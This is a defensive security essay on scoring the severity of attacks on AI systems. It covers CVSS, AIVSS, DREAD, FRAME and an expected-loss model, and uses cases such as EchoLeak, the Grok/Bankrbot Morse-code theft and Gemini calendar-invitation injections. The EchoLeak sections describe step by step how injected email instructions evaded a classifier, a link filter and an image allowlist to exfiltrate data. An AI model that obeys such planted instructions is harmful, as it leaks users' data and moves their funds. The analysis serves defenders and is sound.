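When an attacker manipulates an AI system's decision, the direction of the error determines who is harmed. A lender loses money if the attacker gets a bad loan approved, but if the attacker makes a moderation system remove a rival's posts, the rival is harmed and may never learn why. A manipulated diagnosis could harm a patient more than most tool calls could harm anyone, so the order of the steps is only a starting point.

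A theft in May 2026 shows how text can become a tool call. Someone asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to translate a Morse code message. Grok posted the translation, an instruction to transfer money, and Bankrbot, a separate program with access to crypto wallets, carried it out. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that about $200,000 was transferred from a wallet associated with Grok. The translation would have been harmless if Bankrbot had ignored it.

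The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that Bankrbot once had a rule against acting on Grok's replies, but its developers did not carry it over to the latest version. After the theft they restored the rule, which required no change to Grok. One of the developers said that 80% of the money had been returned.

Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In tests described by Princeton University, a crypto agent asked for permission but still filled in the attacker's address as the default. The approval screen should get the recipient and the amount from a source the model can't edit.

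There are fewer documented cases of output manipulation causing physical effects. SQ Magazine gives unlocking smart-home devices as an example of what Google calls rogue actions, and Brauchler mentions altered stop signs that a self-driving car mistakes for speed limit signs. Unlike a refund, a collision can't be reversed. A car that also checks a map for known junctions has some protection from an altered sign.

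Brauchler suggests treating the model as a potential attacker and denying it any access that an attacker should not have. Few companies could follow this strictly, because an assistant that can't read its user's email can't summarize it. But the idea is useful for judging severity, because the defender only has to ask what an attacker could do with the model's permissions.

For the retailer, the refund tool's limit therefore determines the severity of the refund trick. If a higher limit let attackers take ten times as much each day as in the earlier invented figures, the expected loss would rise from $3,150 to $23,400 a year, and the trick would rank above the false returns policy.

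### How EchoLeak turned an answer into data theft

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, stole data by sending an employee a single email.

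The email's instructions were worded as if they were meant for the employee, so Microsoft's prompt injection classifier did not block the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions, putting the most sensitive information available to it into a web address in its answer.

Nothing had leaked at that point, because the employee was allowed to see the information and the attacker could not see the answer. The rest of the attack depended on how the chat window handled the address.

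In the first version, the address was a link that would send the data to the attacker if the employee clicked it. Microsoft's filter for removing outside links missed one way of writing them. The researchers then used an image, which a browser loads without a click, but Microsoft's page could load images only from a list of approved sites, so the browser blocked the attacker's server. They found a SharePoint service on the list that would fetch the address, although the employee first had to accept an invitation. They then found a Microsoft Teams service that did the same without an invitation.

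Copilot's manipulated answer was much the same in every version. If it had only been displayed on the screen, it would have had no severity rating under Microsoft's bug bar. The version with a link matches the definition of Important, and the final version matches Critical.

Even in this "zero-click" attack, the employee had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many workplace subjects. The chance of success should therefore rise with the number of employees who use the assistant daily.

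*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same product, discovered a year earlier, in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The last step mattered because the attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks EchoLeak down into an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to company data, its tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a route for sending data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, propose keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the model's context, but admit that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. Blocking the route out usually disrupts less useful work, since few employees need their assistant to load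 images from unknown servers.

The customer can't always block the route by which stolen data leaves. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, the provider's own servers sent the request carrying the stolen data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the theft might not appear in the customer's browser or network records. A company that relies on such a tool has to limit what data the tool can read.

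Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral date Aim Labs' report to January 2025 and Microsoft's fix to May, and SC Media cites Microsoft's statement that attackers had not exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral also call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a working product, which is too strong for a demonstration. EchoLeak is good evidence of how severe such an attack can be, but it provides little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

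### Why EchoLeak has two scores

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (Critical) on CVSS, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (High). GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both assessments. Both assessors agreed that the attack worked over a network, was not complex, required no login or user action, and caused a high loss of confidentiality.

Microsoft and NVD disagreed about two other things. Microsoft judged that the attack caused harm beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and did some damage to integrity. NVD judged that it did neither. Under the CVSS formula, the change of scope alone would raise NVD's 7.5 to 8.6, and the damage to integrity accounts for the rest of the gap between the two scores.

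The severity of any manipulated output depends on this question of scope. Here, the question is whether the theft stayed inside one system or the attacker used Copilot to steal from a separate one, the employee's mailbox. Microsoft's answer, that they are separate, seems better for a defender because the company lost documents and emails that existed independently of Copilot.

Two later Copilot flaws help show how much requiring a click lowers a score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one with the same ratings that Microsoft gave EchoLeak, and the same score of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes another, which scored 7.1 and which Microsoft graded Important. Unlike EchoLeak, it required some user action and involved no change of scope. Adding just a click to EchoLeak would lower its score from 9.3 to 8.2, so the click explains only about half of the difference between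 9.3 and 7.1.

The flaw's category has also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak under command injection. GCVE's record now uses a broader category for systems that fail to make output safe before a "downstream component" uses it. This category is more accurate because the data leaked through the chat window and Teams.

### When the wrong answer is all the attacker wants

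EchoLeak's attacker manipulated the answer to get documents, but an attacker who evades a classifier often wants only the wrong answer. If a retailer's fraud filter accepts a false refund claim, the attacker can get the money without breaking into a server, stealing a password or staying in the system.

A Chinese government tax office used face recognition to validate invoices. Criminals stole people's photographs, used deepfakes to make the faces move like live ones, and invoiced the government under the stolen identities. They obtained $77 million. A threat modeller who ranked attacks by how much access the attacker gains would have put this one near the bottom.

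The case comes from *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025). The paper is about when a company should harden a classifier, which means training it to resist altered inputs. Hardening usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so the company has to decide how much accuracy it will give up.

### The cost of hardening a classifier

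Raff and colleagues compare the average cost of errors per prediction for an ordinary model and a hardened one. The ordinary model's accuracy is A, and hardening reduces it by z. Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, whereas in the expected-loss formula it is the yearly chance of success. An error on an honest input costs cₙ, and an error on an attack costs cₐ.

They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and their equation gives the hardened model the same error rate on attacks as on honest inputs. The two models cost the same when:

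cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Subtracting the ordinary model's errors on honest inputs from both sides and collecting the attack terms on the left gives:

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

The left side is what hardening saves on attacks, and the right side is what it costs in extra errors on honest inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

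**z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)**

If both kinds of error count equally, this reduces to z = A × p. A model with 95% accuracy and a 1% attack rate can give up 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Two of the paper's equations contain mistakes, a missing z and a wrong sign, but its results for the case where errors count equally are correct.

The costs are rarely equal. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An honest borrower may return the money, and a court can order repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. The table shows the break-even loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for a model that starts at 95%.

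| Cost of an error on an attack, relative to an ordinary error | 0.1% of inputs are attacks | 1% of inputs are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 10 times | 0.94 | 8.7 |
| 100 times | 8.6 | 47.7 |

At 100 times the cost, the company could lose about 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. The hardened model would then be right only 47% of the time, worse than a coin toss for a yes-or-no decision and too inaccurate to use. Accuracy on honest inputs almost stops mattering at this cost, so the company should look for another way to check the decision.

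The model also leaves out attacks that succeed only some of the time. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a classifier succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a third of attacks fool the ordinary model, the break-even loss at equal costs falls from 0.95 points to about 0.28.

Training costs weaken the case for hardening. Raff and colleagues estimate that a hardened model costs 100 to more than 1,000 times as much to train as an ordinary one. Suppose every error costs $10, 1% of inputs are attacks, and hardening reduces accuracy from 95% to 94.5%. The hardened model saves 4.5 cents per prediction, or $45,000 a year on a million predictions. If the ordinary model costs $1,000 to train and the hardened one costs $100,000, hardening loses money in the first year. Retraining every quarter would make the loss much larger.

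### Why most firms can leave the model alone, and which can't

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do not need hardened models. They argue that attackers have easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could change the patient's record with less effort. They also argue that defenders have cheaper options, most of which involve no machine learning.

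The tax office could have asked for fingerprints, or issued each taxpayer a cryptographic key after an in-person visit. A bank that recognises customers by voice can accept calls only from registered phones. A company can also retrain its classifier regularly, so an attack built against the old version may fail on the new one.

They also recommend checking a random sample of decisions by hand to put an upper limit on p. If reviewers examine 300 random decisions and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of its inputs. This works only if the reviewers can recognise an attack. Even a 1% attack rate is too high where an error on an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error.

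For an average company, Raff and colleagues rate evasion as realistic when the attacker knows little about the model. They rate poisoning as unrealistic, partly because they expect an attacker who has to change a lot of data to choose another method. The experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor weakens that argument, but not the one about evasion.

Their evidence is thin in places. They review eight cases, taken mainly from MITRE's public catalogue, and several are academic demonstrations. Companies have little reason to publish successful evasions, and many never notice them. The cost model also treats p as fixed, but fraudsters share methods that work. The share of attacks a filter faces could rise from 0.1% this month to 5% once a reliable trick spreads.

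Raff and colleagues accept that their advice fails for some organisations. Banks face constant attacks because the rewards are high, and governments face attackers from other states with the resources to try many methods at once. Companies that supply models to others are also at risk, since one successful attack could affect all their customers.

The risk of output manipulation also depends on who can access the model. Cylance, an antivirus company, sold its detector to home users, so anyone could study a copy. Researchers worked out which pieces of text made it classify a file as safe and added them to malicious files. Raff and colleagues consider hardening the model one of the few workable defences in that case, because the company could not control who examined its product. The same applies after a data breach, when attackers may have the model or its training data. Raff and colleagues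 also expect evasion to become more attractive as companies fix their ordinary security problems, so they advise including hardening in long-term plans.

The retailer's fraud filter lies between these cases. Suppose the filter is 95% accurate, 1% of claims are attacks, an ordinary error costs $10 in staff time, and a fraudulent claim that gets through costs $200. A hardened filter could then lose about 16 points of accuracy and still break even, before counting the cost of training. If an employee checked every claim above $50, a successful evasion would cost at most about $50, and the break-even loss would fall to 4.6 points. A hardened filter that lost 10 points would therefore be worth considering only without this check.

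## Scoring the four on one scale

Published scoring methods let a threat modeller compare the four outcomes by giving each a number or a grade, but the methods disagree about the order. CVSS scores code execution more than four times as high as a manipulated answer, while one ranking of threats to AI tools puts prompt injection above code execution. Much of the disagreement comes from what each method leaves out.

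### CVSS v4.0

FIRST, a US non-profit that helps security incident response teams, publishes the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The version 4.0 specification sorts the metrics an assessor rates into four groups. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, threat metrics cover what attackers are doing with it, and environmental metrics describe the organisation that runs the software. Supplemental metrics add information without changing the score.

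Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the eleven base metrics and their possible values. Five concern the difficulty of the attack: where the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), whether the target has to be in a particular state (AT), what privileges the attacker needs (PR) and whether a user has to take part (UI). Assessors use the other six to rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, Low or None, both for the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) and for any other system the attack reaches (SC, SI, SA). The last three replace the "scope" rating on which Microsoft and NVD disagreed over EchoLeak.

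Assessors write their ratings as a string called a vector, which shortens each rating to its first letter. For example, AV:N means the attack works over a network, and VC:H means High harm to confidentiality. The table spells out the vectors for three findings from OWASP, which links each one to NVD's calculator for version 4.0.

| Metric | Code execution without a login | Poisoned memory | Manipulated answer |
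|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position (AV) | Network | Adjacent (the local network) | Network |
| Complexity (AC) | Low | High | High |
| Required state of the target (AT) | None | None | None |
| Privileges needed (PR) | None | High | None |
| User's part (UI) | None | None | Active |
| Harm to confidentiality (VC) | High | Low | Low |
| Harm to integrity (VI) | High | High | Low |
| Harm to availability (VA) | High | Low | None |
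| Harm to other systems (SC, SI, SA) | None | None | None |
| **Base score** | **9.3 (Critical)** | **5.8 (Medium)** | **2.1 (Low)** |

In the first example, a compromised open-source library runs the attacker's code when an agent starts. In the second, an employee with high privileges corrupts the retrieval store of a public relations agent. In the third, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal through conversation until the assistant gives inaccurate results.

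Two of these scores are lower than a defender should expect. The poisoned memory gets 5.8 partly because the attacker is an insider. If an outsider without an account could plant the same text, as with the retailer's support tickets, the same damage would score 8.3. The manipulated answer is scored incorrectly. OWASP rates user interaction as active because the attacker has to hold a conversation, but CVSS uses that metric for people other than the attacker. Correcting this raises the score to 6.3. Code execution still comes first, but its lead over the manipulated answer shrinks from 7.2 points to 3.

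Code execution tends to get higher CVSS base scores because its impact is usually rated High for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and it often needs no login or help from a user. A manipulated answer mainly harms integrity. CVSS also has no metric for money, so a $20 refund and a $20,000 refund can get the same integrity rating.

CVSS's omissions lower the score for data poisoning more than for the other three. A backdoor that stays in a model for 180 days gets the same integrity rating as one that lasts an hour, and the score doesn't reflect a delay of months before anyone uses the trigger. An assessor can record that the harm spreads to other systems, but the rating is High whether a model reaches one company or a thousand. The closest metrics to the cost of retraining are Recovery and Vulnerability Response Effort, which FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists as supplemental,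 so they don't change the score.

### How the value of an asset enters

The environmental group includes three security requirements, one each for confidentiality, integrity and availability. An organisation sets each to High, Medium or Low according to how much it needs that property (Rapid7, 2023). A public returns policy might have a Low confidentiality requirement because anyone may read it, and a High integrity requirement because a false version costs money.

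When nobody sets the requirements, FIRST's formula assumes the highest severity. Setting them can therefore only lower a score, often not by much. With all three at Low, the code-execution flaw drops from 9.3 to 8.9, so a test server with invented data would still have a High-severity flaw.

An organisation can make a larger correction by overriding the base ratings, which the environmental group also allows. If the attacker's code runs in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it, the assessor might change all three High ratings for harm to Low, which lowers the score to 6.9. If the code can do no harm, the score is zero. Bernard found something close to this in Copilot's sandbox.

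Many organisations score only the base metrics, which Christopher Turner, a senior adviser to the NVD programme, calls "simply incorrect" in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*. Rapid7 points out that the optional metrics take time and staff that a company might prefer to use elsewhere. Even a complete score needs a separate estimate of likelihood, since NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

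### OWASP's AIVSS

OWASP designed its AI scale, AIVSS, for agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. A flaw in a passive reporting tool might only let an attacker read a database, but the same flaw in an agent might also lead it to email the data to a competitor.

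The assessor starts with the CVSS v4.0 base score, then rates each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the condition for a full mark on each factor and OWASP's ratings for the three findings.

| Factor | Gets 1.0 if the agent | Code execution | Poisoned memory | Manipulated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | acts in critical systems without human approval | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Tools | has broad, powerful tools | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
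| Language | plans and uses tools directly from written prompts | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context | makes decisions from broad information about its surroundings | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | varies widely in its behaviour, with weak limits | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Opacity | leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Persistence | keeps long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
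| Identity | can take on different roles or cross between customers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | works in a complex system of agents | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **6.5** | **7.5** | **6.5** |

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the amount these factors add to the base score:

**AARS = (10 − CVSS_Base) × (Factor_Sum / 10) × ThM**

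**AIVSS = (CVSS_Base + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor**

ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The defaults are 0.97 for ThM and 1.00 for the mitigation factor. OWASP rounds the result to one decimal place.

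For the poisoned memory, the gap between the base score and 10 is 4.2. Multiplying this by 0.75 and 0.97 gives an AARS of 3.06, so the final score is 8.9.

| Finding | CVSS base | AARS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 9.3 | 0.44 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 3.06 | 8.9 (High) |
| Manipulated answer | 2.1 | 4.98 | 7.1 (High) |

With the corrected base scores of 8.3 and 6.3, the last two would be 9.5 and 8.6.

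AIVSS keeps the order but closes most of the gap, and the algebra shows why. With a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multipliers, the two formulas reduce to:

**AIVSS = 7.275 + 0.2725 × CVSS_Base**

On such an agent, even a trivial flaw scores at least 7.3, which is High. A one-point difference in CVSS changes the result by only about a quarter of a point, so the score depends more on the agent than on the flaw. When the AARS is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises restricting the agent, such as by removing tools or shortening its memory, because patching the flaw will barely reduce the score. The score is less useful for choosing between several flaws in the same agent.

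Persistence has its own factor, but it has little weight. If the public relations agent kept no memory, its score would drop from 8.9 to 8.4. The rating distinguishes only between no memory, session memory and long-term memory, so a false entry that lasts a week counts the same as one that lasts a year.

The mitigation factor has the opposite problem. Strong defences multiply every score by 0.67, so no finding can exceed 6.7. Code execution falls from 9.7 to 6.5, which is Medium, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor". OWASP says 0.67 is provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results. Until then, a defender who claims strong mitigation should name the defence and the test it passed.

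None of the ten factors covers the time before a backdoor activates, the number of products built on a poisoned model or the cost of retraining. AIVSS also adds little for systems that aren't agents. The retailer's fraud filter, for example, would score near zero on many of the factors, so its AIVSS score would mostly repeat its CVSS score.

### Ratings treated as quantities

OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. The increase in harm from 5 to 6 may differ from the increase from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells assessors not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are Critical. It considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because it crosses from Medium to High.

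That last piece of advice gives too much weight to the boundaries between grades. If an assessor lowered one factor for the manipulated answer by half a mark, its score would drop from 7.1 to 6.7 and its grade from High to Medium. Raising one factor for the poisoned memory by half a mark would lift its score from 8.9 to 9.1, which is Critical.

Reasonable scorers could easily differ by half a mark. OWASP gives the poisoned memory a full mark for self-modification because the agent retrieves altered text, but its definition reserves a full mark for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. The formula also subtracts and multiplies ordinal scores, so a warning about how to read the result doesn't fully solve the problem.

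AIVSS contributors don't entirely agree with its results. In a December 2025 survey, they placed manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe of ten risks, yet it scores lowest among OWASP's ten worked examples. The average ratings in the survey differed by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP says this narrow spread supports scoring many interdependent factors, but it could also mean that the contributors had no clear ranking.

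### Threats to the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 57 threats to systems that use it.

They first sorted the threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft method whose six categories are spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action when there is no record of it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. STRIDE produces no score, so they added DREAD, also from Microsoft. DREAD rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, each up to 10, and adds the ratings.

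| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Command injection | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 47.5 |
| Tool poisoning | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 46.5 |
| Remote code execution | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| Training data poisoning | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 25 |

Tool poisoning here means hiding instructions in a tool's description, which the assistant reads when it decides which tool to use. It is a form of indirect prompt injection and doesn't involve training data.

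The researchers give code execution and prompt injection the maximum rating for damage, and code execution ranks lower only because they consider it harder to reproduce. DREAD therefore mixes severity with likelihood, as Microsoft's bug bar does. Because DREAD adds the ratings, ease of attack can also make up for a lack of harm. A threat with no damage and the maximum rating for everything else would score 40, which is Critical.

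Training data poisoning scores low for reasons that have little to do with its effects. The damage scale has levels for disclosed information, compromised data and a destroyed or unavailable system, but none for a model that behaves wrongly. The researchers rated poisoning as "information disclosure", worth 5 points, although they had classed the threat as tampering. Poisoning also scores 0 for discoverability, which measures how easily an attacker finds the weakness. That rating accounts for half of the 20-point gap between poisoning and code execution. DREAD doesn't rate how long a defender takes to notice an attack, although a hidden backdoor does much of its damage before it is noticed.

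The four researchers, all at the New York Institute of Technology, assigned the scores themselves. They based some on their own understanding and testing, and others on a published list of the top 25 MCP vulnerabilities. They used the high score for tool poisoning to justify testing it on seven MCP clients, the programs that connect an assistant to its tools. Five of the seven didn't check tool descriptions for hostile content before passing them to the model. The test is good evidence that many clients are exposed, but it doesn't show that tool poisoning is worse than code execution.

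### Calendar invitations and Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) assesses indirect prompt injection attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. The attacker places the injection in an email, calendar invitation or shared document, which Gemini reads when the user asks about their messages or meetings. The paper demonstrates 14 such attacks, including stealing emails, starting a video stream and opening the windows of a flat.

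The scoring method adapts ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for the cybersecurity of cars. The method grades impact on four scales (financial, operational, safety and privacy) and keeps the highest grade. To get the likelihood, it averages six ratings from 0 to 3 for the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and for how much the user has to do. A matrix then combines impact and likelihood.

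Suppose an attacker with a laptop and little expertise can write an invitation in less than a day and send it at any time. The attack needs only the user's email address and an ordinary question about upcoming meetings. Its likelihood is (3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.67, or "very likely". Combining this likelihood with the paper's examples of impact gives the following risks.

| What happens | Impact | Risk |
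|---|---|---|
| The assistant deletes a meeting, which the user can easily reschedule | Minor | Medium |
| The assistant turns on the boiler | Moderate | High |
| The assistant opens the windows, and a burglar could get in | Severe | Very High |
| The attacker steals emails or records the user | Critical | Critical |

The same injection gets four different grades here, much as prompt injection does in Microsoft's bug bar. The operational scale grades damage by how much effort it takes to undo, which neither CVSS base scores nor DREAD does. But the method has no scale for duration, even though permanent memory poisoning is one of the five types of threat it covers.

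Taking the highest impact gives an attack that is severe in all four ways the same grade as one that is severe in only one. Averaging the likelihood ratings can hide an obstacle that stops the attack completely. An attack that requires knowing the assistant's secret implementation scores 0 for knowledge, but with full marks on the other ratings it averages 2.5 and still counts as very likely.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as High to Critical. They scored attacks they had built and tested on their own accounts, and they openly aimed to change the industry's view that such attacks pose little risk. The demonstrations are strong evidence that the attacks worked, but the percentage also depends on which attacks they chose to analyse. After considering mitigations, they rated the remaining risk as Very Low to Medium. In response, Google called the techniques "theoretical"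 but also reported a high-priority effort to address them, with more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of links and better detection of injections.

### FRAME asks about each system

The scales so far leave the assessor to work out how much a wrong answer would matter in a particular system. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) instead uses a questionnaire for the people who run the system. One question is how severe the impact would be if an attack made the model give incorrect outputs for specific inputs. Similar questions cover exposed training data and wasted computing power. *FRAME* converts their answers to numbers from 0 to 1.

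Other questions cover how easily an attacker could carry out each attack. The owner answers them separately for each type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. FRAME multiplies the answers that apply, so a single zero rules an attack out. This avoids the averaging problem in the Gemini assessment. FRAME then looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published research and produces a risk score from 0 to 10.

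In one test, the attacker could pose as a buyer at an online shop that used a model to rank product reviews. Repeatedly rewording a review to raise its rank scored 5.984, while copying the model scored 2.682. Privacy attacks ranked unusually high for a system that detects malware in email, because its owners had to protect sensitive messages and comply with regulations. A fixed table of severities could not have reflected that difference.

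Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems. In every case the owners agreed with the main threats it identified, and three experts rated its overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. But both groups saw FRAME's results before judging them, which makes agreement more likely. Having them rank the attacks without seeing the results would have been a stricter test.

The method has technical weaknesses too. FRAME rescales the ease of each attack against the easiest and hardest on its list, so scores from different systems may not be comparable. Its success rates come from academic papers, 56% of them about computer vision. A language model extracted the records, with an average accuracy of 0.8 in a check of 50. The printed formula for impact also contradicts the text. It subtracts each severity from one and multiplies the results, so an attack with a single impact of severity 0.9 would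 score 0.1. The researchers write that the total should rise with severity, so they probably meant to subtract the product from one, which would give 0.9.

FRAME covers attacks on machine-learning models, such as evasion and poisoning, so it can't rank all four outcomes. Its questions are still useful, though. The retailer could ask the manager of its refund team what a week of wrong refunds or a false returns policy would cost. The answers would give better figures for the expected-loss formula than a general severity scale could.

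### Signs of a bad score

A score is of little use if almost everything is rated critical. OWASP rates seven of its ten example risks Critical and none below High. Of the 57 MCP threats, 41 (72%) are High or Critical, which is little help to a defender who has time to fix only five. The share is nearly the same in the Gemini assessment.

The scale often stops too low for the organisation using it. The Gemini assessment rates any loss above $10,000 as Critical, which is reasonable for a private individual. In the invented figures for the retailer, a successful code execution costs four times as much as a false policy, but both would get the top financial grade. The retailer should set the top of the scale near the worst loss it could plausibly suffer.

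Decimals make false precision harder to spot because they look like measurements. Huang and colleagues define High as 25 to 39 and Critical as 40 to 50, then label a threat Critical at 39.5, which falls between the two ranges. FRAME's 5.984 has three decimal places, although it rests partly on an owner's estimate of severity. A defender can test a ranking by moving each doubtful rating up and down one step. If two findings swap places, the defender should treat them as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as which is cheaper to fix.

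A single score can count the same chain twice. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses an agent to infect a company's development systems. OWASP rates the harm to other systems High in the CVSS vector, then gives the agent a full mark for its connections to other agents. The double counting has little effect here because the base score is already 9.4, but it has more effect when the base score is lower.

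The more common mistake is to list one attack several times. The MCP ranking gives prompt injection 10 for damage, presumably because of what it can lead to, and also lists code execution and data theft as separate threats. If the retailer did the same with a planted support ticket that reaches a shell, it could record three alarming findings from that one ticket: a poisoned memory at 9.5, a manipulated answer at 8.6 and code execution at 9.7.

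Scoring the whole chain once combines the difficulty of getting in with the harm at the end. An outsider can file the ticket without special privileges, but the attack is complex and a later customer has to ask a related question. If the attacker then gains full control of the server, the vector is AV:N/AC:H/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N. Its CVSS base score is 7.7 (High), and the retailer has one finding to fix.

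## Re-ranking for the asset and the deployment

An attack gets the same CVSS base score at a shoe shop as at a bank, and the optional environmental metrics only partly correct for this. The expected-loss formula, p × (d × t + c), is specific to the organisation because the defender supplies every value: the chance of success in a year (p), the daily loss (d), the days to eviction (t) and the cost of clean-up (c). It ranks a different attack first for a shop's chatbot, a card-fraud classifier and a coding agent. It does not work for the training cluster of a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models. The probabilities and sums of money in these examples are invented to show the method, and defenders should replace them all with their own.

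### Assets before attacks

Before filling in the formula, a defender needs to know what could be lost. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) recommend listing assets before attacks. Teams usually take an attack from a catalogue such as ATLAS and look for a way to carry it out on the product. The researchers object that this makes a team analyse the product again for every new attack.

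In this method, the team lists the assets at each stage, from collecting data to running the model. For each asset, it records whether an attacker could read it, change it or only add to it. If a component comes from outside, the team writes down what an attacker might have done to it earlier, and justifies any trust in it with evidence such as the supplier's reputation. The team then lists the minimum capabilities each known attack requires. An attack is in scope if the attacker could get all of them.

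Their worked example is a backdoor in a classifier that screens adverts for extremist images. The attacker has to add images to the training data and submit adverts that contain the trigger. Someone who poisons the data but can't afford the advertising space gains nothing. The attacker doesn't need to read or change anyone else's data, so a retraining pipeline that accepts outside images is enough. A more capable attacker could compromise the software library that varies the images during training. Developers rarely save those varied copies, so the stored dataset would look clean afterwards and t would probably be longer.

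The method determines whether an attack is possible but doesn't estimate the loss, so it works best as preparation for the formula. Each requirement lowers p, while the asset largely determines d and c. The team also has to check that one attacker can meet all the requirements, because the printed procedure lets any capability on the list satisfy a requirement. A careless team could combine an employee's access to the data with a customer's right to place adverts.

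Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also advises starting with assets, and its list includes users' safety and their trust in the output. It warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets like these, although it gives no figures. In the formula, lost trust counts as zero unless the defender assigns it a value.

For the four systems, the list might start like this:

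| System | What an attacker could take or corrupt | What any outsider can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's chatbot | Customer records on the server, answers to customers | Send messages |
| Card-fraud classifier | Decisions to approve payments, training data | Make payments, which become training data |
| Coding agent | The company's live software and the keys to it | Publish text or code that the agent may read |
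| Frontier training cluster | Weights, and the behaviour of every model trained there | Publish web pages that may enter the training data |

### A shop's chatbot without tools

A small shop has a chatbot that looks up product pages and answers questions. It can't issue refunds or take any other action, but its server also holds customer records.

| Attack | p | d | t | c | Loss if it succeeds | Expected yearly loss |
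|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 0.02 | $20,000 | 10 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Output manipulation | 0.50 | $500 | 5 | $5,000 | $7,500 | $3,750 |
| Poisoning | 0.05 | $1,000 | 30 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $2,500 |

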